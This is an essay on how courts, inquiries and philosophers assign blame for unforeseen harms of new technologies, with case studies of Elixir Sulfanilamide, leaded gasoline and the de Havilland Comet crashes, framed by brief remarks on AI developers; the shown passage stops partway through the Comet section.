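# Blame for unforeseen harms of new technologies: the historical precedents and what they mean for AI developers

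## Foreseeable, unforeseen and unforeseeable harm

A harm is unforeseen when the maker did not expect it. It is unforeseeable when no competent maker could have expected it with the knowledge and tests available at the time. The distinction matters because makers of new technologies often say, after an accident or an outbreak of illness, that no one could have known. Courts, inquiries, regulators and the public have been responding to that claim for about a century, in cases from leaded gasoline in the 1920s to lawsuits against AI developers in 2026. AI developers can make a similar claim, since trained models sometimes behave in ways that nobody specified or expected.

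In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it. It killed more than 100 people in 15 states. The owner, Samuel Massengill, said that he and his chemists "not once could have foreseen" the results and that he felt no responsibility. But Ballentine (1981) points out in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the liquid was lethal, and that researchers had already reported in medical journals that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Massengill may well have been sincerely surprised, but his company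 could have discovered the danger before selling the drug.

### Five meanings of one excuse

"No one could have known" can mean five different things. Take an invented product, a new adhesive for wooden floors. Some years after it goes on sale, people who live with the floors develop scarred lungs, and doctors trace the scarring to a vapor that the dried adhesive gives off in damp rooms. The manufacturer announces that no one could have known. Depending on the facts, this could mean any of the following:

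- No one could have found out. The vapor forms through a reaction that chemists had not yet discovered, in amounts too small for any instrument of the day.
- A test existed, but the manufacturer did not run it. Three months in a warm, damp chamber would have revealed the vapor. The company tested only strength and drying time.
- Outsiders knew. A university toxicologist had published a study of the same vapor in rats, and nobody at the company had read it.
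- The manufacturer knew and kept quiet. Its own laboratory had detected the vapor, and a manager put the memo in a drawer.
- The manufacturer knew the class of harm but not the instance. Its chemists understood that adhesive vapors can hurt people who breathe them. They expected headaches, not scarred lungs.

The harm is unforeseeable only when no one has discovered the reaction. A product can pass through several of these situations while it is on the market. The reaction might be unknown to science at launch, the toxicologist might publish in year four, and the company's laboratory might confirm the finding in year six, with the adhesive still on sale in year eight. The company could then truthfully say that the harm to its first buyers was unforeseeable, but it could not say the same about its last buyers.

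The line between a class of harm and an instance of it is the hardest to draw, and two British rulings from the early 1960s fall on either side of it. In the first, a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil fouled a wharf's slipways, as anyone could have expected. Then molten metal from the wharf ignited floating cotton waste, which set the oil alight, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators neither knew nor ought to have known that this oil would burn on water. The case went to the Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia at the time. In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, Viscount Simonds (1961) gave its decision that the operators did not have to pay for the fire because they could not have foreseen that kind of damage.

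The other ruling is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and a boy was severely burned in the explosion that followed. It was easy to foresee that a lamp could burn a child, and the judges held the Post Office responsible even though the explosion itself was not easy to foresee. Lord Morris wrote that it made no difference that the defenders had not envisaged "the precise concatenation of circumstances".

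So the outcome depends heavily on how widely a judge draws the class of harm. "Burns" covered an explosion, but "damage from spilled oil" did not cover a fire. The adhesive company would win if the class were headaches and lose if it were injuries from vapor. Judges therefore have some room to choose the outcome first and then draw the class to fit it. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair.

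### What the maker knew and what it should have known

Lawyers separate actual knowledge, which is what the maker knew, from constructive knowledge, which is what a court treats the maker as knowing because a competent maker would have found it out. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, Justice Schreiber (1984) wrote for the New Jersey Supreme Court that constructive knowledge holds a manufacturer to the standard of an expert in its field. The manufacturer must keep up with the science and may have to run its own tests. It must also consider complaints from doctors and consumers, because enough complaints about a drug give the company the information it needs to warn people.

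The facts of that case show how much is still open to dispute. Carol Ann Feldman had gray teeth because her father, a doctor, had given her a tetracycline antibiotic between 1960 and 1963. He identified it as Declomycin, which Lederle had sold since 1959 without any warning about teeth until December 1963. One researcher had reported in 1956 that tetracycline builds up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. Another reported in 1959 that 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis had dark stains on their teeth after massive doses. Feldman's expert said that Lederle should have started investigating in 1956. Lederle's expert answered that the published cases all involved cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses, that Declomycin was new, and that permanent teeth take two and a half years to come through. Even the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, told the company in 1963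 that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin in particular, as opposed to other tetracyclines. A jury sided with Lederle, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment and sent the case back. Schreiber asked whether the available data supported a reasonable inference of danger, which is a lower standard than proof.

Makers often answer such claims by pointing to the state of the art, meaning the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale. This differs from industry custom. Testing in a damp chamber is part of the state of the art even if every adhesive company customarily tests only strength and drying time.

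All of this depends on someone having done the research. Injured people need evidence that the product caused their illness, and a company that never studies its product's effects doesn't produce any. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues that firms have repeatedly postponed or reduced their liability by controlling what scientists can learn about their products, and that this is sometimes cheaper than giving up a harmful but profitable activity. She wants courts to make large companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

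How a court treats the maker's knowledge depends on the rule of liability. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, so the excuse that the harm was unforeseeable, if true, is a complete defense. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness and covers harm from defective products or dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas. In theory, it should make the excuse irrelevant.

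When the complaint is about a missing warning, Schreiber found the two rules close to equivalent in practice, because a court will assume the maker knew only what it could have known. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," he wrote. Two years earlier, in an asbestos case, his court had made manufacturers liable even for hazards they could not have known about. According to a document from the New Jersey Courts, the policy objection was that this went too far, and the *Feldman* ruling was part of the retreat. Statutes in some legal systems instead provide a development-risk defense, which frees a producer from liability if the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

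### How much care is enough

No company can run every conceivable test, so constructive knowledge leaves open how hard a maker has to look. The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether his absence counted as the owner's fault. He wrote that the duty to take a precaution depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

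B < P × L

Suppose that the damp-chamber test costs the adhesive company $200,000 and that the injuries, if they happen, will come to $50 million. If the chance of injury is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $500,000, and a careful company runs the test. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000, and a careful company may skip it. The answer flips where P equals B divided by L, here at 1 in 250. (This assumes that the test would certainly catch the problem and that fixing it would cost nothing. A test that catches the problem half the time is worth half as much.)

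Experience gives at least a rough idea of P for barges in a crowded harbor, but a new adhesive has no accident record. A chemist who has never come across the vapor cannot say whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and those two guesses lead to opposite answers. A company that has not thought of the hazard will in effect set P at zero, and the formula then requires no precaution. To learn P, the company would first have to run the test.

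The formula can still help in this situation. If the possible loss were $5 billion, the break-even probability for the same test would drop to 1 in 25,000, and anyone claiming that the true chance was lower would need to be very confident. It is therefore hard to justify skipping a cheap test for a very large harm, even when nobody can estimate P. The formula gives little guidance when the harm is moderate and the test is expensive.

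Hand never claimed much more for the test. Before the barge case, Hand (1940) wrote in *Conway v. O'Brien* that none of the three factors could in practice be estimated in numbers. After the barge case, Hand (1949) added in *Moisan v. Loftus* that statistics on the probability "never are" available. He called attempts at such equations "illusory" and useful at most for showing which factor matters in a given case. The legal scholar Richard Wright found eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test, but none in which he used it to decide whether someone had been negligent.

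### When ignorance excuses

The legal rules rest on an older moral principle that ignorance excuses only if it is itself blameless. Aristotle observed in *The Complete Aristotle* that we punish people for their very ignorance when they are responsible for it, as when it comes from drunkenness or carelessness. But someone who puts sugar in a guest's tea, with no way of knowing that it contains arsenic, does have an excuse, and Alvarez and Littlejohn report in *When Ignorance is No Excuse* that philosophers disagree little about such cases.

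Philosophers disagree about what makes ignorance blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses what he thinks is a light switch in a gym, starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. He might not have known what the switch did because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", an earlier wrong that produces the later ignorance. But if John didn't realize that throwing the booklet away was wrong either, the blame has to come from a still earlier act, and the same problem can arise again. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that people deserve blame only if they knowingly did wrong at some point in the chain. That would excuse an adhesive company whose staff never thought about damp rooms. It would also excuse most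 ordinary wrongdoers, which is why most philosophers think the argument is mistaken.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick replies that people are to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid, if they stayed ignorant through vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. This holds even if they did not notice that they were doing anything wrong. His view is close to the legal concept of constructive knowledge, although a court does not need to find a vice.

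### Four verdicts

Agreeing that a maker should have known about a harm does not settle what should follow. Moral blame is the judgment that someone deserves reproach. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the injured. Criminal guilt requires a conviction, and for serious crimes prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. Regulatory reform changes the rules for everyone afterward, and a legislature can do this without blaming anybody.

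These verdicts can differ widely. A company that took every possible care may still owe damages under strict liability. In *Moisan*, a driver skidded on an icy patch of road at night and injured his passenger. Hand was willing to assume the driver had been negligent, but saw only "the kind of carelessness which all of us fall into every day". Vermont law let guest passengers recover damages only for gross negligence, so the driver owed nothing.

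The moral case against Massengill over its liquid drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, was strong, but American law in 1937 neither required safety tests nor prohibited the sale of poisonous drugs. Federal officials had to seize the stock for misbranding, because "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, and it didn't. Ballentine notes that they would have had no charge if the label had said "solution". The deaths caused by the drug helped push Congress to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, which created a new system of control over new drugs.

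Judging any such case means asking what the maker and others knew at the date of sale, and what a competent maker could have tested by then. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known, makes both questions harder than they sound. The next questions are when the first credible warning came and how the maker responded. Massengill's first telegrams asked salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the elixir without mentioning that it could kill; the company sent a stronger message only when the FDA insisted. The last question is who paid: the company, its insurers, the public or the people it injured.

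## Leaded gasoline, 1921–2021: a danger pointed out before wide use

Massengill could have discovered the danger of its elixir with a few animal tests. Scientists warned the makers of leaded gasoline about lead poisoning before the fuel went on sale, but it was still sold somewhere in the world for 98 years.

Leaded gasoline was ordinary gasoline with a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that stops engine knock. A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, but too much makes the mixture detonate instead of burning evenly. Detonation makes a knocking sound, wastes heat in the cylinder walls, and can damage the engine. Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), thought curing knock would make engines at least 50 percent more efficient.

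Thomas Midgley, who ran fuel research under Kettering, tried one chemical after another. Iodine worked at 3 percent of the fuel and aniline at 2 percent, but nobody could supply enough of either. Heavier elements tended to work better, so his team turned to lead and tested tetraethyl lead on December 9, 1921. They later found that about one-thirteenth of 1 percent was enough. The lead fouled the spark plugs, so they added a bromine compound to carry it out through the exhaust, as Kettering explained in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) on the new fuel. Midgley won a chemistry medal in 1922 and later invented CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

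### The warnings before the first sale

Lead was one of the best-known industrial poisons. The physician Alice Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning among workers in Illinois alone. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, names four scientists who warned Midgley and Kettering directly. One of them, Charles Kraus, had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The Public Health Service also asked in a letter whether the fuel might endanger the public. Midgley replied in December 1922 that his company had considered the problem very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in Dayton, Ohio, on February 1, 1923.

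Midgley later told Ohio health officials that GM's staff had investigated both acute and chronic toxicity for a considerable time before that date, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier letter. Either way, GM knew of this kind of harm, but it did not know how much lead a garage worker or passer-by would absorb and had not tried to find out.

The first people to die were workers who made or handled the concentrated additive. Seven died between September 1923 and the fall of 1924 at GM's plant in Dayton and at a New Jersey plant of the chemical company DuPont, and nobody outside the companies connected the deaths. Standard Oil of New Jersey, GM's partner in the new Ethyl Corporation, then opened another plant at its Bayway refinery. In late October 1924 men there began to hallucinate and snatch at imaginary insects, and several ended up in straitjackets. Five died within a week. (Kovarik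 elsewhere puts the Bayway toll at seven.)

Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions, and at a press conference he poured the liquid over his own hands to show it was safe. But DuPont engineers had visited Bayway that September and found the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential company report that Kovarik quotes. New Jersey closed the plant, and several cities and states banned sales. A grand jury investigation ended in February 1925 without charges.

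### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on May 5, 1925, two weeks before a conference that Surgeon General Hugh Cumming had called in Washington. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls the suspension a masterful public relations exercise. Cumming opened the conference by explaining that no federal law let his service control such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Most speakers thought factories could make the additive reasonably safely with closed machinery, ventilation and medical checks, but they disagreed about the exhaust.

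Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, and he used it to estimate the lead. An engine burning leaded gasoline gives off the two in a roughly fixed ratio. He calculated that someone breathing the air of a busy street for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead, if all of it left the engine. He cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard worked out that treating all American gasoline would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year across the country. (By 1973, the peak year, refiners were using about 200,000 tons.)

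Hamilton pointed out that lead is a slow, cumulative poison whose symptoms are easy to miss. A factory could control it, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She wanted chemists to find a substitute. In the middle of the First World War, British chemists had replaced a solvent in the coating of fighter planes after it killed 12 workers.

Frank Howard of Standard Oil, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the world's petroleum, and said that fears alone could not justify giving it up. He had some evidence. Detroit health officials had interviewed 170 people who had handled the fuel or the concentrated fluid for an average of 11 months, and had found nothing worse than temporary burning and blotches on the skin. Eleven Ohio cities also reported no illness. Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would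 recognize a mild case of poisoning from inhaled tetraethyl lead. Lead also builds up in the body over years, so 11 months of apparent good health was weak evidence that the additive was safe.

Ethyl's claim that it had no real alternative was even weaker. Howard himself told the conference that blends with benzol (benzene) had made up 70 percent of the motor gasoline used in Baltimore in 1923. Four months later he wrote to Kettering that such blends were at least as good as leaded gasoline at preventing knock. Benzol was poisonous too, as Howard noted, but alcohol was another option. Kovarik found a US government report from the week before the conference showing that about two dozen other countries routinely used alcohol blends, and GM had been studying alcohol since 1916.

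### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young physiologist from Cincinnati whom GM had hired in 1924 to protect its Dayton workers, supplied the argument that served the industry for the next four decades. If anyone showed that leaded gasoline was an actual danger to the public, he said, distribution would stop "from that moment". But nobody should discard such a valuable material on the basis of opinions. Alan Loeb, who has written the history of this argument, calls it the Kehoe rule. It has four premises:

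- Tetraethyl lead brings a large and certain benefit.
- Only facts can outweigh a benefit of that kind.
- The critics have so far offered only opinions.
- The company will withdraw the product as soon as someone proves that it harms the public.

The company may therefore go on selling until the proof arrives.

The benefit was real, but what mattered was the advantage over benzol or alcohol, and Kehoe did not compare them. It was also unfair to call the critics' case mere opinion. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, said that doctors had been observing people exposed to lead dust for more than a century, and that lead from an exhaust pipe was still lead. He considered the hazard established and only its size unknown. (He admitted that he could not say how severe it was, which is the best point in Kehoe's favor.)

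The promise to withdraw the fuel meant little, because nobody could enforce it and Kehoe did not say how much evidence would be enough. The proof he wanted would also have to come from people who were already ill. According to Nriagu, Loeb objected that Ethyl could not lose, since the company would have been right to sell the fuel if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, the public would be harmed until someone proved it.

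Several doctors wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Haven Emerson of Columbia said that no possibly dangerous new chemical should go on retail sale until someone had shown it to be harmless "beyond doubt". No product could meet that standard if it were taken literally. Pennsylvania's chief of industrial hygiene objected, more practically, that without sales there would be no exposed people to examine. Emerson and Henderson answered that researchers could supply the fuel to some garages for a trial without selling it to the whole country. This was a sensible compromise, but it needed independent researchers and several years.

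### Who did the research

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who took about seven months. In January 1926 they reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations controlled it. They had examined garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities and found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To judge the risk to the general public, they relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik objects that the engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and that lead cannot accumulate in an engine indefinitely.

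The committee knew its evidence was limited. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said the investigation must continue. According to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*, many members thought the study "half baked". But the Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry.

Most of that research went to Kehoe. The lead industry built his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Industry supplied nearly all the money for American lead research over the next 50 years, according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998).

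Kehoe's main finding was that everyone has lead in their body. Whenever he tested supposedly unexposed people as a comparison, he found lead in them too. When he reported such a result at the 1925 conference, Edsall told him that something must have gone wrong, since other laboratories rarely found lead in normal people. Kehoe later tested farmers in a village outside Mexico City, who turned out to be eating from pottery that contained lead. He concluded that lead was natural, that the body could cope with it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. However, if the comparison group has also absorbed lead, the exposed group will look normal. Kehoe may have sincerely believed his results, but his rule required proof of harm, and the leading laboratory in the field was using a baseline that concealed it.

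Other researchers had trouble studying the question at all. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behavior problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Kovarik writes that lead industry officials offered Byers research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and his research did not continue.

### Patterson, the court and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), challenged Kehoe. Patterson was trying to work out the age of the earth from lead in meteorites, but stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He built an ultraclean laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, which gave him the clean baseline that Kehoe lacked. According to Caltech, he estimated in a 1965 paper that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. He argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels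 for natural ones. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could demolish it.

Patterson then lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe insisted there was no evidence that the public's exposure had increased. When a senator asked whether he was certain, he answered that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive". Later measurements of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediments supported Patterson. But he had shown only how much lead people carried, not that these amounts were injuring them.

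The government acted before anyone had filled that gap. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in other exhaust pollutants, and carmakers planned to meet them with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages, from an average of 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges struck down the rule. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full federal appeals court in Washington restored it. The court read the act as precautionary, so the EPA could restrict an additive that endangered public health without first proving that it had hurt anyone. The court thereby rejected Kehoe's rule, although according to Kovarik none of the lawyers had heard of the 1925 debate.

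Strong evidence of harm to ordinary children followed in 1979. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, and his team collected baby teeth from some 2,500 schoolchildren near Boston because teeth, unlike a blood test, provide a record of past lead exposure. They compared 58 children who had a lot of lead in their teeth with 100 who had little. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group averaged about 102 on an IQ test and the low-lead group about 107, and differences in family background did not explain the gap. In teachers' ratings of more than 2,100 children, behavior problems were more common at higher lead levels.

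A study like this cannot rule out every other cause. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but official inquiries cleared him, and researchers in other countries found similar effects.

Blood lead fell along with the lead in gasoline. American children under six averaged 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s, far below Kehoe's threshold, and by 1996 the national average was 3.6. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles that year, and most of Europe had done so by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

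### The damage and who paid for it

In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or nearly three per person. They used blood lead measurements from national health surveys, estimated levels before the surveys began from gasoline consumption, and converted each age group's childhood exposure into lost IQ points. The total is rough, and it includes some harm from paint and other sources, since the surveys measured all the lead in a child's blood.

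No one in 1925 predicted lower IQs in apparently healthy children, but Edsall did foresee the general kind of harm. He said that for every recognizable case of lead poisoning, many more people would suffer vague ill health that doctors would overlook.

The makers nevertheless faced little liability. Ohio's compensation system paid the Dayton workers who filed claims, and such systems usually replace lawsuits against the employer. Members of the public had a harder problem, because someone who has lost three IQ points has no way of knowing it, let alone of proving that the lead came from gasoline rather than paint. The companies could also cite the 1926 committee and decades of Kehoe's publications as the state of the art. They had paid for much of that science themselves, and Wagner thinks courts should stop rewarding this kind of control over research.

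The makers of lead paint, like those of leaded gasoline, had plenty of warning. By 1934 nine countries and Queensland, Australia, had decided to ban or restrict lead paint, according to *Round and Round It Goes*. American courts disagreed about what the makers owed. In 2008 Rhode Island's supreme court overturned a verdict against three manufacturers because they no longer controlled the paint by the time it was poisoning children. In California, ten cities and counties persuaded the courts that three companies or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for the insides of homes with actual knowledge of the danger, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The California plaintiffs could identify particular houses and ask for money to make them safe, whereas most of the lead from gasoline had blown away or settled into the soil, where nobody could trace it to a particular car.

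## The Comet crashes, 1952–1955: an inquiry that blamed no one

Unlike General Motors, which sold leaded gasoline without measuring how much lead the public would absorb, the British company de Havilland tested the Comet, the first jet airliner, well beyond what the regulations demanded. De Havilland began designing it in 1946, and British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) started carrying passengers in it on May 2, 1952. Despite the testing, three Comets broke up in flight within two years, killing 99 people. The inquiry into the last two crashes concluded that nobody had been negligent.

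### Pressure and metal fatigue

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as existing airliners, to carry a profitable load over a useful distance. People cannot breathe properly at that height, so the engines fed air into a sealed cabin. The pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi). This difference, known as P, was about 50 percent greater than in other airliners, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The cabin swelled slightly on every climb and shrank on every descent.

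Pressure stretches the skin of a plain, thin tube with a stress of

stress = P × r / t

where r is the tube's radius and t is the thickness of the skin. The Comet's cabin had a radius of about 61.5 inches, and its aluminum skin was only 0.036 inches thick beside the windows, according to Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*. A plain tube of that size would carry about 14,000 psi, and the alloy broke at about 65,000. But a window is a hole, and the pull that the missing metal would have carried has to go around it. The stress is highest at the corners, and tighter corners make it worse. The Comet's windows were rectangles with corners rounded to a radius of three inches.

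High stress matters because of metal fatigue. Metal can hold a large steady load for years yet crack under a smaller load applied repeatedly. The closer the stress gets to the breaking point, the fewer repetitions the metal survives. Steel can survive any number of repetitions of a low enough load, but aluminum alloys generally can't. All of this was known by the 1940s. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, dates the first article on fatigue to 1837.

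### Three crashes

On May 2, 1953, a Comet broke up in a violent thunderstorm six minutes after leaving Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed severe gusts or the pilot's handling of the controls, and the official cause has never changed.

On January 10, 1954, another Comet was climbing through about 27,000 feet on its way from Rome to London when a radio message from the crew stopped in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba with 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet flights and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications. It also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because gusts load a wing much more often than a flight pressurizes a cabin. De Havilland had also pressurized a section of cabin 18,000 times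 the year before, and its designers believed this removed any doubt about fatigue there.

Passenger flights resumed on March 23, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later, a Comet flying from Rome to Cairo broke up near Naples at about the same point in its climb, killing 21 people. BOAC stopped all Comet flights again, and the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness.

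### The water tank

Arnold Hall ran the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government's aviation laboratory at Farnborough. On April 18 he decided to test a whole cabin. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, so his engineers put a Comet in a tank, filled both with water and pumped more water into the cabin. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would be mild and leave the evidence intact. The engineers repeatedly raised and released the pressure while bending the wings to imitate gusts.

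The test aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurized flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window. The total of 3,060 was less than a third of the 10,000 flights de Havilland had planned for. The lost aircraft had made even fewer. The one lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples had made 900.

The gap is less puzzling than it looks, because no two cabins are quite the same. Sheets of metal vary slightly in thickness, and every rivet or bolt hole raises the stress around it by a different amount. Under high stress, these small differences have a large effect on how soon a crack starts. Engineers call the resulting spread "scatter", and experience suggested that the longest-lived of a set of nominally identical structures could last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. The three Comets differed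 by a little more than 3 to 1. A later test supports the idea of wide variation. Atkinson and colleagues pressurized another Comet cabin and saw the first crack at 5,248 cycles, and the first failure came at about twice the life of the cabin in the tank. (They did not load the wings, which probably accounts for part of the difference.)

Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still had doubts. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail at about 1,000 flights if a Comet typically lasted 3,000. He accepted that the tank test showed fatigue was a possible cause, but thought investigators had to rule out every other cause before calling it probable.

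By the end of August the Royal Navy had recovered about 70 percent of the Elba aircraft, using underwater television to search the seabed. Paint and scratches on the wings showed that pieces of the cabin had struck them while they were still attached, so the cabin had burst before the wings broke off. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of one of these windows. The Elba break did not start at the passenger windows, although they are usually blamed. The Naples aircraft lay in water too deep for salvage, and the court could only call the same cause "at least possible" for that crash.

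### What de Havilland had calculated and tested

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ times its normal working pressure (P) without permanent damage and to have a design strength of 2P. De Havilland designed for 2½P and tested two large sections of cabin to 2P. It believed that a cabin that survived this test undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P, and the Air Registration Board and other experts agreed. The company had estimated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners in normal flight. Even at 2P the stress would be 56,000 psi, still below the breaking strength, so the stress in normal flight seemed to leave a wide margin against fatigue.

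But 28,000 psi was an average over two or three inches of skin. RAE engineers attached strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near a window corner of the tank cabin. They estimated that the stress at the edge reached 43,000 psi on every flight, about two-thirds of the breaking strength. De Havilland objected that this would mean 86,000 psi at 2P, which should have torn its test section apart.

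The objection did not account for aluminum's ability to stretch before it breaks. At 2P, the metal at the corners stretched permanently, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin sprang back and squeezed the stretched patches. The next time the cabin was pressurized, those patches started out compressed, so their peak stress was lower than before. The section had survived the overload and become more resistant to fatigue because of it.

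In 1952, military engineers began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, and in June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 repeated loadings as a test. In July, De Havilland applied about 16,000 pressurizations to the front test section, which had already been through about 2,000. The skin failed at the corner of a window, but 18,000 was so far above the planned 10,000 flights that the company considered the Comet safe. However, the company had taken the same section to 2P twice during development, and to lower overpressures many more times. No Comet carrying passengers had gone above about 1⅓ P. The inquiry thought the overloading explained at least part of the difference between 18,000 and 3,060, though it had no direct proof.

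### The finding of no negligence

Lord Cohen, a judge in the House of Lords, led the inquiry with three technical assessors and reported in February 1955. Critics had argued that de Havilland's stress calculations were too crude and its tests inadequate. Cohen replied that the company had wanted the calculations only as a sound basis for extensive tests, which it trusted more, and that this was good engineering practice at the time. He did not blame the company for using few strain gauges or for relying on the test to 2P "in the then state of knowledge". He formally found that the Elba accident was not due to any party's negligence, and he found no evidence of negligence in the Naples crash either. Nobody at the hearings suggested that de Havilland had willfully taken unnecessary risks. Boeing, by contrast, later left pilots uninformed about flight software involved in the 737 MAX crashes.

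The House of Commons seemed satisfied. Hansard (1955), the official record of Parliament, shows members praising the investigation and asking about costs and future orders, but none asked who was to blame. Unlike Ethyl, de Havilland accepted the findings and shared what it had learned with other manufacturers. It still lost a lot of business. The redesigned Comet 4 entered airline service in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707, so de Havilland no longer had a lead.

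### Does the acquittal hold up?

It is fairly convincing for May 1952. De Havilland had gone further than the rules required, and the regulator shared its mistaken belief. But a belief can be customary throughout an industry and still lag behind the state of the art. The assessors' note on fatigue, printed as an appendix to Cohen's report, described the principles for designing against it as "widely known and soundly founded" and applied them to pressure cabins as well as bridges and engines. The principles were to limit the highest stress, allow for local peaks and test several specimens. Cohen wrote that better methods of calculating stress already existed and deserved wider use. In de Havilland's favor, the assessors noted that fatigue failures after only a few thousand loadings were rare, so engineers had little experience of them.

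Fatigue was foreseeable as a class of harm. Several transport aircraft had already lost wings to it, and de Havilland had tested the Comet's wing for it. Nevil Shute, an engineer and novelist, had built *No Highway* (1948) around an airliner that was likely to fail from fatigue after about 1,400 hours. Lienhard reports the historian Henry Petroski's view that Shute was following sound engineering instincts. Whether de Havilland should have foreseen the crashes again depends on how broadly one defines the class. Many engineers could have predicted fatigue somewhere in a new airliner, but hardly anyone expected it in a cabin that had passed a test to 2P.

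The verdict is much weaker for September 1953. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry he had known that overloading the test section might have lengthened its life. He still thought 18,000 pressurizations left an ample margin, because no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurized flights. Cohen found this reasonable.

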